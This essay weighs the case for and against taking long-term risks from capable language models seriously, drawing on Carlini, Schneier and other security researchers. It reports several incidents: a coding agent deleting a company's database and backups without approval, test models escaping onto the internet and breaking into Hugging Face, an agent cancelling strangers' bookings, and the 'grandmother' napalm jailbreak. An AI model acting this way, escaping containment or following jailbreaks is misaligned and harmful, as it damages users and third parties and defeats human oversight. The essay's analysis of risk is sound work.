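# Long-term risks from capable language models: the case for taking them seriously and the case against

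## What the dispute is about

Large language models are computer programs that learn patterns from vast amounts of text and use them to write, answer questions and, increasingly, do skilled work. The best-known example is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. The long-term risks of these models are the harms that could follow if they became much more capable or far more widely used. Computer security researchers disagree about how much attention these risks deserve. Some who once thought the models harmless now think it is worth working to prevent mass unemployment, engineered pandemics and even human extinction. Others think that talk of extinction goes well beyond the evidence, and that the right response to the incidents so far is to improve familiar security practices.

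Much of the quarrel is about facts and forecasts. Some of it comes from loose vocabulary, which is easier to clear up.

### Models, agents and the people who attack them

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths. In training, an algorithm runs text through the network and adjusts the connections when the output is wrong, repeating this until the outputs are useful. Developers then refine the model by rewarding the answers they prefer. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished model follows. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), produced with guidance from more than 100 experts, found that even developers often struggle to predict which abilities a model will acquire and how it will behave. In this dispute, a capable language model is one that can program, do research or find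 security flaws about as well as a skilled person.

An agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser or access to a company's servers, and permission to carry out many steps without a person approving each one. For example, an agent can log in and cancel a hotel booking, while a chatbot would only explain how. Bengio and colleagues point out that people have less chance to step in before an agent's mistake does damage.

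Security researchers study how attackers can make computer systems fail. Some do penetration testing, which means attacking a client's system with permission to find its weak points before a criminal does. Others look for flaws in widely used software and report them to its maintainers, or use the same methods on AI models. A vulnerability is a flaw that somebody could abuse, and an exploit is a working way to abuse it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maintainers don't yet know about, so they have had zero days to repair it, and even careful users have no fix to install.

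Language models have a weakness of their own, in that inputs called jailbreaks can get around their safeguards. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from causing harm, such as training it to refuse certain requests. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) recalls an absurd jailbreak that worked on ChatGPT, in which the user asked the model to play a grandmother who used to recite the steps for making napalm as a bedtime story. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, wrote the essay in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models.

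The terms misuse and misalignment distinguish harms by their source. In misuse, a person uses a model to do harm, as when a swindler has it write letters to pensioners. Misalignment is a model's consistent pursuit of something that its developers and users did not intend. Carlini (2025), in *Are large language models worth it?*, compares this to the chess program Stockfish, which has no desires but picks moves that lead towards a win from any position. A misaligned model would steer just as dependably towards some unwanted result. A single blunder, such as wiping a file, is an accident rather than misalignment.

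The same break-in could be a case of misuse or of misalignment. If a thief jailbreaks a model and has it find a zero-day and write the exploit, that is misuse. If an agent finds and uses the flaw to reach something nobody asked it to reach, investigators have to consider misalignment. Some harms involve neither. If cheap models took over most office work, many people could lose their income even though every user obeyed the law and every model worked as intended. Bengio and colleagues classify such harms separately, as systemic risks.

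### When, how capable, how bad

Writers on AI commonly sort these harms into "near-term" and "long-term" ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, reviewed the definitions in use and found that the labels stood for several different contrasts, sometimes within one definition. For example, one author defined near-term issues by date, as those society is dealing with today, but long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced.

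The phrase "long-term risk" covers at least three separate questions: when the harm would come, how capable a model it would require, and how bad it would be. People who confuse them end up answering claims that nobody made. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the actual disagreement was over how important and how feasible it was to start work on the problem immediately. Carlini says more bluntly that distance in time is no excuse, because "in 20 years, it will be 20 years from now."

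Five cases show how far the answers can come apart. The last column belongs to a further question, the state of the evidence.

| Case | When | Capability it needs | Severity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted company database | Already happening | That of 2026 models, whose errors do the damage | One firm and its customers | Documented cases |
| Mass personalised fraud | Under way, with room to grow | Little beyond the models of early 2025 | Modest for most victims, large in total | Many cases, poor statistics |
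| Mass unemployment | Perhaps within years | Good-enough work across many whole occupations | Severe for a society, though it could recover | Early and mixed signs |
| Engineered pandemic | Unknown | Expert guidance for a novice in one field | Catastrophe | Tests of models and expert judgement |
| Human extinction | Unknown; some researchers fear it within a decade | On most accounts, far superhuman ability and freedom to act | Total and permanent | Argument, laboratory results, personal estimates |

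The database case happened on 24 April 2026, when a coding agent called Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, wiped the data of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* relays the founder's account that a single call to the firm's cloud provider removed the production database and its backups. *AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology* (Farrant, 2026) adds that the agent was on a routine task, deleted the data to "fix" a problem without any person's approval, and left the company with an outage of more than 30 hours. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the AI incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), classifies the lost reservations and customer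 records as realised harm. The harm did not require a better model, and a better one might well have avoided the mistake, although its owners might also have trusted it with more.

Personalised fraud, such as a convincing fake email from the target's boss, takes a human swindler hours or days of research, so only rich targets are worth the effort. In March 2025 Carlini judged that models not much better than those of the day could do this research on everyone. He thought mass unemployment would need models "quite a bit better". In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported no effect on overall employment, some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations such as writing, and disagreement among economists about what would follow.

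Carlini places an engineered pandemic later still, among the harms that would require models to outdo people at basically every task, and calls extinction "just another point on the same spectrum". This rough ranking by capability is helpful because a reader who finds extinction absurd can still accept the earlier steps. But the middle of the ranking is doubtful. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Guiding somebody through one kind of laboratory work is a narrower skill than doing most of what lawyers, accountants and programmers do. An engineered pandemic could therefore become possible before mass unemployment, and it would be much worse.

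Extinction is harder to classify because it could happen in more than one way. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* uses "doom" to cover both people using AI to build biological weapons and AI systems escaping human control, and these don't require the same kind of model. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He specifies both a timeframe and a severity, which many warnings don't.

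Critics often call such claims speculative, which is a statement about the evidence and leaves the other three questions open. Bengio and colleagues describe solid empirical evidence on AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities, but mostly modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory for harms that depend on future capabilities. Thin evidence does not mean that a harm is improbable, just as a doctor cannot call a disease unlikely because the test results have not arrived. The evidence can also change quickly, as it did in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing a security test got out onto the internet and broke into the systems of the AI start-up Hugging Face.

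A more careful form of the complaint is about what research can achieve now. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His reason, which Prunkl and Whittlestone quote, was that nobody can work productively on the problems of a planet where no one has set foot. This argument was stronger in 2015, when there were no capable language models to experiment on, but it would still apply to any harm that researchers cannot study using today's models.

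### Soot and climate change

Carlini compares the camps to groups one might meet outside a coal-fired power station. Neighbours protest against the ash and soot, people from further away protest against climate change, and counter-protesters want the electricity and deny both harms. The first two groups are natural allies, because neither harm makes the other less real. Carlini argues that people who work on the present harms of language models should likewise join forces with people who work on later ones.

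This seems a sound reply to anyone who treats one harm as a reason to ignore the other, but the comparison is weaker on remedies. Closing the plant ends both the soot and the carbon dioxide, whereas measures against different harms from AI can conflict. For example, Carlini notes that some people who fear extinction want every computer chip to report its calculations to a government authority, which would greatly reduce privacy. Carlini thinks that so little sensible work has been done that, for now, almost any of it helps everybody.

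The climate comparison also makes the long-term case look stronger than it is. Burning more coal in the same furnaces is enough to warm the climate further, but the worst harms in the table require better models than now exist, or at least a use of present models that nobody has yet seen. Someone who accepts every documented harm but expects progress to stall can therefore reject the long-term worry without denying any measurement. Carlini grants this, and would advise against work on the more remote risks if models were certain to level off within a year or so.

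Few of the security experts who doubt the extinction warnings resemble the counter-protesters in the coal analogy, whose imaginary placards include "Pollution is good for you actually!" The analogy leaves out people who agree that there is a problem but dispute what kind of problem it is. One of them is Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, who spoke to Hall in September 2026 for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Dinaburg considers the year's break-ins by AI agents alarming enough to act on, but describes them as mainly security incidents. He suspects that better security practice is a more attainable place to start than alignment, the problem of making a model's conduct match what people want.

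### What "taking it seriously" asks for

People who agree that a risk is real may still disagree widely about what to do. At a minimum, "taking it seriously" means hearing out the argument. Carlini mostly disagrees with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for the claim in its title, but asks its critics to give scientific reasons instead of saying it sounds like science fiction.

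Studying the risk takes up the time of researchers who could be working on something else. Carlini looked through the papers at the 2025 Conference on Language Models and found that about 80% were devoted to making models better and 10 to 20% to anything close to safety, depending on how generously one counts. Carlini then appealed to the people behind the 80%, and does not want anyone to move from working on present harms to working on future ones.

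Preparation means putting defences or rules in place before the harm arrives. By late 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI were running automated filters over most of their models' traffic to catch attempts at biological weapons work. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year, according to Bengio and colleagues. Such frameworks typically consist of if-then commitments, which are promises to take a stated measure if a model reaches a stated level of ability. A sceptic who is sure that no model will reach that level can easily make such a promise, because they expect never to have to act on it.

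A ban or a long pause on AI development needs a far stronger case than a research grant does, because it would forgo or delay whatever good the models might do, in medicine for instance. One can consistently hold that a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies a large research programme but not a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Carlini raises the possibility of a pause if society cannot control even the nearer harms, but does not expect one to happen. Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": if they act early, they may lock in measures that do not work, and if they wait for proof, they may leave people exposed.

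Much of the disagreement among security researchers is about which of these responses the warnings are meant to support. In August 2026 OpenAI published an open letter calling for collective work on cyberdefence. More than 100 organisations signed it, including Dinaburg's employer, Trail of Bits, and Hubinger's, Anthropic. The two researchers disagree, but their employers agreed on that much preparation. Carlini would count it as a win if everyone accepted that the risks are real and then argued about whether to turn the "safety dial" to 7 out of 10 or to 11. That may be too hopeful, because the argument would still include whether to keep building the models at all.

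The dispute has a short history and was still going on in December 2026. In 2019 OpenAI held a dinner in San Francisco on the implications of GPT-2, an early language model, and Carlini went on Google's behalf to argue that the worry was unreasonable. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and governments held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The first *International AI Safety Report* came out in January 2025, followed by Carlini's two essays in March and November and the second report in February 2026. PocketOS lost its database in April. In July, the Hugging Face break-in occurred and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into real systems three times during tests. In September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views by Axios' count,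 and Hubinger publicly agreed.

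## How some security researchers changed their minds

Nicholas Carlini spent eight years studying adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a machine learning model. In the standard demonstration, an attacker changes the pixels in a photograph of a cat by amounts too small to notice, and the model labels the picture as guacamole. In his November 2025 essay, Carlini expresses no regret about the work, but he concedes that this attack never gave people much to worry about.

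Carlini was even less worried about language models. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (2025), he reviews his talks from roughly 2018 to 2021 and finds that he was "clearly and obviously wrong" about what the models could become. He had thought of them as "fun toys" that might help with single tasks such as translation, and he held that view through several groundbreaking releases. When Google's PaLM could explain jokes, he thought this was cute and wanted to be told once it could do something useful.

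Carlini had doubts because language models learn by predicting the next word, and he was fairly sure that such training could not produce answers that stayed coherent for more than a few paragraphs, or any internal picture of the world. In about 2021 he committed to accepting that he was wrong if models passed this limit, and they later did.

During the same period, at a dinner in 2019, Carlini argued against OpenAI's caution over GPT-2. He still thinks he was correct about the model itself, which "caused exactly zero damage to anyone". But he now says that he was right for the wrong reasons, and that this is worse than being wrong for the right ones. GPT-2 was harmless because it was incompetent, and several companies were working hard to make its successors competent. His mistake was to argue about GPT-2 when other people were worrying about later models, though nobody in 2019 could be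 sure that those models would become capable enough to be dangerous.

Using the models seems to have changed Carlini's mind more than any argument about superintelligence did. In August 2024, the programmer Simon Willison quoted him as saying that he had spent a few hours a week with various models for a year and now wrote code at least 50% faster. He moved to Anthropic partly because he was frustrated with the obstacles to publishing his research at Google DeepMind. He said at the time that making the technology safe would take a lot of progress, "and soon".

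By November 2025 Carlini was spending about half his working time on risks he would once have called science fiction. In one project, he measures how well models can automate break-ins. In another, he looks for ways to stop jailbreaks that would let someone use a model to help make a biological weapon, if models ever became good enough for that. He leaves extinction and misalignment to others because he does not know how to do effective research on them.

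For Carlini, this work also meant giving up, or at least qualifying, the common view among security researchers that software is a neutral tool. He once said on a podcast that nobody blames a debugger, a program for finding faults in other programs, when someone uses it to write an exploit. He would never restrict access to debuggers or hammers, but he would not let just anyone enrich uranium in a garage, even though uranium is only an element. Language models still feel like tools to him, but he thinks it would be irresponsible to promise never to class them with weapons.

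Carlini's public statements in 2026 were mostly about hacking. In March 2025 he had declined to discuss models that could find zero-days in Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, because, he said, such models could obviously cause "mass havoc". About a year later, according to Risky Business' *Feature Interview* (2026), he gave a conference talk in which he showed Claude Opus 4.6 finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in popular open-source projects. He told the audience that models could not have done this three or four months earlier, and that the twenty-year balance between attackers and defenders was probably ending.

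In April Anthropic finished a stronger model, Claude Mythos, and gave it only to selected partners. Willison (2026) thought this restriction necessary in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*. In June the US government restricted the export of another Anthropic model, Fable, after somebody found a jailbreak, and Carlini was one of three Anthropic employees who reportedly went to Washington to discuss it with the Commerce Department. A danger he had set aside in 2025 as too obvious to argue about had become part of his job. That is a reason to listen to him about the other dangers on his list, though it doesn't show they will arrive as quickly.

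### Schneier's signature

Bruce Schneier, who teaches public policy at Harvard and is one of the best-known writers on computer security, has changed his views less. In his 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, he described himself as "less worried about AI" and wrote that fear of it mainly reflected society. He thought most of the risks already existed in simpler machines. For example, a driverless car is dangerous if someone hacks it, but so is an internet-connected car with a driver. He also quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had joked that there would be annoying machines, and then grumpy ones, long before any truly menacing ones. Schneier concluded that people would see new security risks coming well in advance.

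On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation, published a one-sentence statement. It said that the whole world should make it a priority to reduce the danger of extinction by AI, and it put that danger in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Bove (2023) reported that more than 300 people signed it, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Schneier also signed it, but two days later he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction."

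He explained that he had read the sentence as a comparison, so his signature shouldn't be counted as support for the view that AI might kill everybody. He put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI in the same category, as risks "worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over", and thought that spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was a very low bar. He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and should learn not to sign group statements. He also agreed with the commentators Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who believed that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off.

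In 2025 Schneier wrote an endorsement for Yudkowsky and Soares' *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He called the book sober and the risks of AI "very real", and said that "both skeptics and believers" needed to understand its arguments. This surprised some readers of his earlier writing. But he did not say that he agreed with the title, or whether he was a skeptic or a believer.

Schneier's newspaper and magazine articles from 2026, collected in *Essays* (Schneier 2026), show more of a change. He treated the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face as a sign that attempts to control the technology were futile and that governments should turn to defence. With the computer scientist Barath Raghavan, he compared AI agents to the genies of folklore, who grant wishes literally and ruin the people who make them. In one of their examples, an agent got its user into a full gym class by cancelling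 other people's bookings. They proposed a "Genie coefficient" to measure the gap between what people ask for and what they mean.

How models themselves behave, which hardly comes up in the 2018 passage, had therefore become one of Schneier's main subjects, but extinction had not. In July he called the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies society's greatest risk, and in October he and the political scientist Seva Gunitsky wrote about how AI strengthens dictators. He now shares many of Carlini's worries, but he has not taken back what he wrote in June 2023.

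### Others who moved, and some who did not

Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of the RSA encryption method, changed his mind faster. The annual RSA security conference has a panel of famous cryptographers, who used to be calm about AI. Threatpost's *Cryptographers Dismiss AI, Quantum Computing Threats* describes an earlier session at which Ron Rivest, another co-inventor of RSA, was "skeptical there will be much of an impact" on computer security. Until 2022, Shamir thought that AI might help defenders but would be of little use to attackers. At the 2023 panel, after ChatGPT had appeared, he said, "I've completely changed my mind", according to the security company ReversingLabs. He now expected people to misuse ChatGPT's perfect English "on a massive scale". Cisco Talos' *Threat Source newsletter* (2023) records that he foresaw a major impact on social engineering, which means tricking people into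 handing over money or passwords.

Two maintainers of widely used software reported a similar reversal in spring 2026. Greg Kroah-Hartman works on the core of Linux, and Daniel Stenberg runs curl, a tool that programs use to transfer data. Both had been receiving plausible but worthless bug reports, which they called "AI slop". Kroah-Hartman, whom Willison quotes, had found them rather funny. Then, within about a month, the reports became good, and Stenberg was soon spending hours a day on them.

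Both men changed their minds about what existing tools can do, and Shamir's change of mind was about fraud. Neither was making a forecast. Of these researchers, only Carlini has connected a change of view about today's models to an argument that ends in human extinction, and he doesn't expect that outcome. He finds *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, coherent but "quite unlikely".

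Other experts saw little reason to change their minds after the events of summer 2026. Artem Dinaburg of Trail of Bits, who regards the break-ins as mainly security incidents, would not predict the future when Hall interviewed him. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Vishal Misra, a professor and vice dean of computing, as saying that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security of the test environments was "extremely lax". On this view, the incidents are evidence that companies are careless, and a security expert who already knew that has learned nothing new.

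The same facts worried Nidhi Aggarwal, chief product officer at the security company HackerOne, much more. Aggarwal argues, also in Hall, that existing defences were developed against human attackers, who have to sleep, and that thousands of agents that coordinate and never stop trying will eventually find a way in. Dinaburg and Aggarwal could disagree about whether familiar methods will be enough next time even if they agreed on every detail of the Hugging Face break-in.

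Some people don't dispute the problem but don't want to work on it. After Carlini gave a talk at CRYPTO, a cryptography conference, an audience member asked why cryptographers should have to work on AI safety when they hadn't caused the problem and only wanted to do their "nicely scoped math proofs". Carlini admits he has no great answer.

At most five of these people changed their minds, and two of those are maintainers rather than security researchers. Their stories are also easy to find for reasons unrelated to how typical they are. A famous cryptographer who reverses himself on stage makes news, but someone who thought language models were harmless in 2019 and still thinks so has no reason to write an essay about it, and usually neither does someone whose worries have faded. To find out whether the profession as a whole has shifted, someone would have to ask a random sample of security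 researchers the same questions several years apart. The five stories are useful mainly for the reasons these people gave, which others can check.

### The argument in four premises

None of these researchers sets out the case as a formal argument, but the parts of it that they share fit into four premises:

1. Language models may become far more capable than they are today.
2. Models that capable would make very large harms possible.
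3. Nobody can rely on present safeguards to prevent those harms.
4. Preparing for the harms may take longer than the warning allows.

The conclusion is that some preparation should begin now, before anyone knows whether the harms will occur. It also depends on the usually unstated assumption that preparing would do some good without being too burdensome. The argument includes no estimate of how likely the harms are and no reference to extinction.

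The first premise is a modest claim. Carlini wrote in March 2025 that he would not be surprised if models outdid human experts at most intellectual work within three to five years, or if they improved only in ordinary ways. Anyone who rejects the premise has to be confident that the improvement will be ordinary. Carlini was once confident of a particular limit and turned out to be wrong. His mistake is a reason for others to be cautious, but it does not prove that there is no limit. He still believes that "something fundamental" will get in the way, though he has no idea what it will be.

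The second premise links a model's ability to the harm it could do. GPT-2 was too weak to do anything terrible. Carlini argues that more capable models could weaken a protection that people rarely notice. A specialist in biology could probably make something dreadful already, but the training that provides the skill also teaches why nobody should use it that way. A model could give the skill to someone who had never had the training. Carlini adds that a large attack normally takes several people with different expertise, and each new recruit might go to the police. Someone with a good enough model would need fewer recruits, or none.

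An obvious objection is that an attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory practice as well as knowledge. Carlini also acknowledges a RAND study which found that the models of its day were no more help in planning a biological attack than the internet was. The premise is therefore a claim about better models, and those models have to be tested before we can judge it. Someone can also accept the premise without concluding that AI will cause human extinction, as Schneier did in 2023. A harm the size of a pandemic is large enough to support the argument.

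Security researchers have the most to add on the third premise, because their work is breaking safeguards. Carlini spent years studying images altered to fool a model, such as a picture of a cat that it labels as guacamole. The field had a simple goal, which was to make the model label a picture correctly even when someone has tampered with it. In a 2024 remark that Willison recorded, Carlini estimated that researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on the problem in ten years and had made very little progress. He then told people working on the alignment of language models that they had "a harder problem and maybe less time". He explained that it is easy to make a model look safe. It will refuse if someone asks how to kill everybody, but there are countless ways to ask the same question, and some of them will work.

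That is good evidence that safeguards fail against determined attackers, but weaker evidence about how much the failures matter, which depends on the harm. A filter that blocked 99% of attempts to write fraudulent emails would be a great success, because the remaining 1% would do about 1% of the damage. The same filter would be much less reassuring if a single successful attempt could start a pandemic. The argument over Fable in June 2026 was partly about this, since even a narrow jailbreak may be tolerable or disastrous depending on what it lets people do. Anthropic said the jailbreak that had alarmed the government was potentially narrow, and still maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Mythos, meaning one that works on almost any request.

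Misra's complaint about lax test environments is the best reason to doubt the third premise for agents. If an agent escapes an environment that a company failed to isolate properly, the incident shows little about how well isolation works, since proper isolation might have held. But the premise is about present safeguards, as companies actually build and run them, and on that reading Misra's complaint supports it. The complaint also implies a simpler remedy than most alarmed people have in mind, because isolating test environments properly is much easier than developing a new kind of model.

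The fourth premise is that institutions adapt more slowly than AI improves. Carlini observes that political and social change is harder to bring about than technical change. He imagines courts still arguing about who is liable for a wave of AI-assisted attacks, and legislators still designing an income for people who have lost their jobs, while the models keep improving. The cryptographer Matthew Green gave a more precise example in October 2026, about public-key encryption, which lets a customer and a bank exchange secrets online without having met. Willison (2026) quotes him as giving a 15% chance that people will effectively lose confidence in the current algorithms. Green argued that AI can produce such a surprise far faster than people can agree on new standards and install them, so only those who have prepared will recover.

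Encryption is an unusually favourable case for this premise, because engineers know roughly how to prepare. They would need replacement algorithms and software that can switch to them. For many of the other harms, nobody knows how to prepare, and work done too early may be aimed at the wrong target. Carlini and his colleagues, for example, spent years defending image classifiers against an attack that almost nobody carried out in earnest. That work still trained people to deal with attacks on language models, which is an inefficient way to prepare but better than none. In 2023 Carlini co-wrote a well-known paper on adversarial attacks against language models, and some of today's jailbreaks, which look like gibberish to a human reader, are closely related to the altered cat photographs.

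Schneier and Dinaburg both take the risks seriously but propose different responses. Schneier, in 2026, seems to accept that models are getting more capable and that nobody can control them reliably, and he concludes that policy should concentrate on defence. Dinaburg would start with ordinary security practice. It is harder to find a security researcher who has looked at the evidence from 2026 and thinks nothing needs to be done.

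### Would extinction come last?

In March 2025 Carlini gave two reasons for talking about fraud, surveillance and unemployment before extinction. He thinks extinction is "strictly less likely" than these harms and would come strictly after them. Both claims need some qualification, but if they are true, they suggest a comfortable plan of dealing with the nearer risks, learning from them, and extending the same policies to the more remote ones.

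The first can be put as a small piece of probability theory. Let E stand for extinction caused by AI, and L for the occurrence of at least one of the lesser harms. If E cannot happen unless L does, then every possible future that contains E also contains L, and

P(E) = P(L) × P(E | L) ≤ P(L)

where P(E | L) is the probability of extinction given that a lesser harm has occurred. Someone who puts the chance of a lesser harm at 40%, and the chance that extinction then follows at 5%, has to put extinction at 2%.

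Comparing a person's estimates with each other is a useful way to check whether their opinions are consistent. Someone who shares Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for extinction within a decade must also give at least one lesser harm a probability of more than 10% in that decade. The check doesn't work between people. Carlini thought in 2025 that there was at least a 10% chance of US unemployment above 10% within five years if nobody intervened. His figure for unemployment is similar to Hubinger's for extinction, but they don't contradict each other because they are different people's guesses.

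The formula also doesn't give the size of the gap between the two probabilities, which would be almost equal if the lesser harms nearly always led to extinction. And a less likely harm may still deserve more effort. A 2% chance of killing eight billion people amounts, on average, to 160 million deaths, about twice as many as in the Second World War. Carlini's recommendation to start with the likelier harms is advice on persuasion, since people find it easier to imagine losing a job than to imagine machines blacking out the sun. It is sensible advice for a speaker, but it doesn't settle how to divide a research budget.

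It is also unclear whether extinction requires the lesser harms. Carlini argues that a system that could kill everyone would have to be highly intelligent and able to act without supervision, so it could certainly do the lesser things too. But a system that is able to cause a harm may not cause it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that models become able to do most office work, and that governments prevent mass unemployment in four out of five such cases. The chance of mass unemployment is then 10%. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that models go on to become able to kill everyone, and that half the time they do. The chance of extinction is then 15%, which is higher than the chance of mass unemployment even though extinction requires more capable models.

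Carlini's claim is too strong if it means that extinction is less likely than each harm on the list. A much safer claim is that extinction is less likely than at least one of those harms occurring, because a world with models that powerful would probably have suffered at least one of them first. Even that isn't certain. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the machines spend a couple of months covering the prairies with factories and solar panels, then release biological weapons that kill almost everyone. People see plenty of strange things before then, but no smaller epidemic that could serve as a warning.

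The plan of starting with the nearer risks depends more on timing than on probability. The lesser harms have to come long enough before the greater ones for people to respond. Carlini explicitly assumes a slow takeoff, in which years pass between the first generally capable models and models that are superhuman at enough things to threaten everyone. If that interval is ten years and a government needs three years to pass and enforce a law, a disaster near the beginning can lead to rules that are in force before the more dangerous models arrive.

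In a fast takeoff the interval is days or weeks, perhaps because a model repeatedly rewrites its own code to make itself more intelligent. The lesser harms might still come first, but only by two weeks or so. Or they might not come at all, because a company would have no time to lay off its staff and a police force would have no time to build a surveillance system. Extinction could then happen without the lesser harms, so both the inequality and the schedule would fail. Carlini accepts that his argument "falls apart" in a fast takeoff, but he thinks one is unlikely.

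The events of 2026 fit a slow takeoff so far. Brooks's joke predicted that annoying machines would come before menacing ones, and a deleted database, a stolen place in a gym class and a break-in at a start-up are much what it described. This is somewhat encouraging. But a fast takeoff would begin only once models could improve themselves quickly, and until then it would look the same as a slow one. We therefore can't infer from small accidents now how long the interval between annoying and menacing machines will be.

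The advice is also in some tension with the fourth premise. If preparation may take longer than the warning allows, it seems risky to wait and learn from the nearer harms how to handle the remote ones. The advice is consistent with the premise only if the same preparations help with both. Better isolation for agents, for example, would help against a careless coding assistant today and a much more capable model later. But retraining people who have lost their jobs, however worthwhile, would do nothing to stop a misaligned superintelligence.

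Carlini describes a second way he could be wrong. Takeoff could be slow and the lesser harms could arrive when expected, but people might get used to them instead of using the time to act. Wealth would become concentrated, surveillance would become normal, and legislators would still be debating laws when the dangerous models appeared. He does not dismiss this possibility, and he wants those who expect extinction to keep pressing for action while he tries to persuade everyone else by pointing to the nearer risks.

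## How capable could the models become?

The first premise is that language models may become far more capable. In his March 2025 essay, Carlini asked readers to keep "wide error bars" on this and to take two futures seriously. In one, models soon outdo human experts. In the other, progress levels off after another year or two, and companies build the models into many products without changing the future of humanity. Carlini expected something in between, but he disagreed with the many people he knew who ruled out one extreme or the other. Alignment researchers in San Francisco considered him a naysayer, and the average programmer thought he was crazy.

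### Limits that models have passed

Many people grant that the models are improving but believe that some fundamental limit lies ahead. Carlini compares this view to saying that a taller tower gets you closer to the Moon, and a hot-air balloon closer still, but neither will ever reach it. He used to think of language models this way. He now argues that the comparison fails because physics explains why a balloon cannot leave the atmosphere, and nobody has found a similar law for language models. People have only a list of things they expect the models never to do.

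Carlini gave four examples of claimed limits on models, and noted that three were already partly wrong. One was that models could never learn from a handful of examples. By then OpenAI's o3 had solved puzzles from a test called ARC-AGI after seeing three examples or fewer, though at great expense. Another was that models could never produce anything better than their training data, but models trained on weak players' chess games had played better than anyone did in those games. The third was that a model does a fixed amount of calculation for each word, so it could never reason beyond a fixed number of steps. Models get round this by writing out their intermediate steps, because each extra word adds another round of calculation.

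The fourth limit was that models could never generate new knowledge. Carlini called this perhaps the last barrier he could think of. He found it hard to define precisely, because most new ideas are old ones applied to a different problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. It shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. But even on Buckmaster's account, the agents completed a proof that mathematicians had wanted for decades, so it is hard to see what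 this limit would still mean.

This doesn't rule out a fifth limit. People tend to remember the predictions that failed and forget the ones that still hold, so a list of broken barriers can make such predictions seem less reliable than they are. The record mainly shows that confident statements about what models can never do have been a poor guide. Carlini offered to write a paper with anyone who could name a set of tasks that people find trivial and no model would soon be able to do. He put the chance that models would manage the tasks within a year or two at about 70%, which leaves a substantial chance that they would fail.

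### The Moon programme and the burden of proof

Carlini's own case for a plateau is about money. NASA, the US space agency, received about 0.1% of the federal budget when it was founded in 1958. By Carlini's figures, that share grew tenfold in three years and another fourfold in the next four. Somebody looking at the trend in the mid-1960s could reasonably have expected a lunar base and people on Mars. Within five more years the share had halved, and it never recovered. The engineers had relied on brute force, and progress stalled because the public stopped paying for it, not because they had reached a physical limit.

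Language models have also improved partly because developers have spent more on training them. Carlini estimates that the most expensive training run cost a few tens of thousands of dollars in 2019 and a few tens of millions five years later, roughly a thousandfold increase. Another thousandfold increase would bring the cost to tens of billions, and one more would bring it to tens of trillions, about what the US economy produces in a year. Growth in spending has to slow at some point, and progress would slow with it unless researchers find ways to get more from the same money.

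Carlini thinks that anyone who claims they can build a machine that outperforms people at everything has to show that it is possible, and can't just challenge others to prove that it isn't. But he also wonders, without deciding, whether someone who expects a trend to break before training grows another thousandfold should have to explain why, if the trend has already held through a millionfold increase.

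How much support a claim needs seems to depend on how strong it is. A forecast of superhuman models by 2030 needs a lot of support, and so does a forecast that progress will stop by then. The first premise includes neither forecast, so it would fail only if a plateau were nearly certain.

### Checking Carlini's signs

Carlini named some signs that would favour each future. If progress was going to continue, he expected a paper or product within a year or two that showed how to train the next generation of models on the outputs of the current one. That has happened, but the test was easy, because his essay already described how the Chinese company DeepSeek had made its model R1. DeepSeek gave an earlier model hard problems and trained it to do more of whatever had led to right answers. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which has turned out to be very important. Lorica (2026), in *The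 Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later o3. The two were about equally good at predicting text, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

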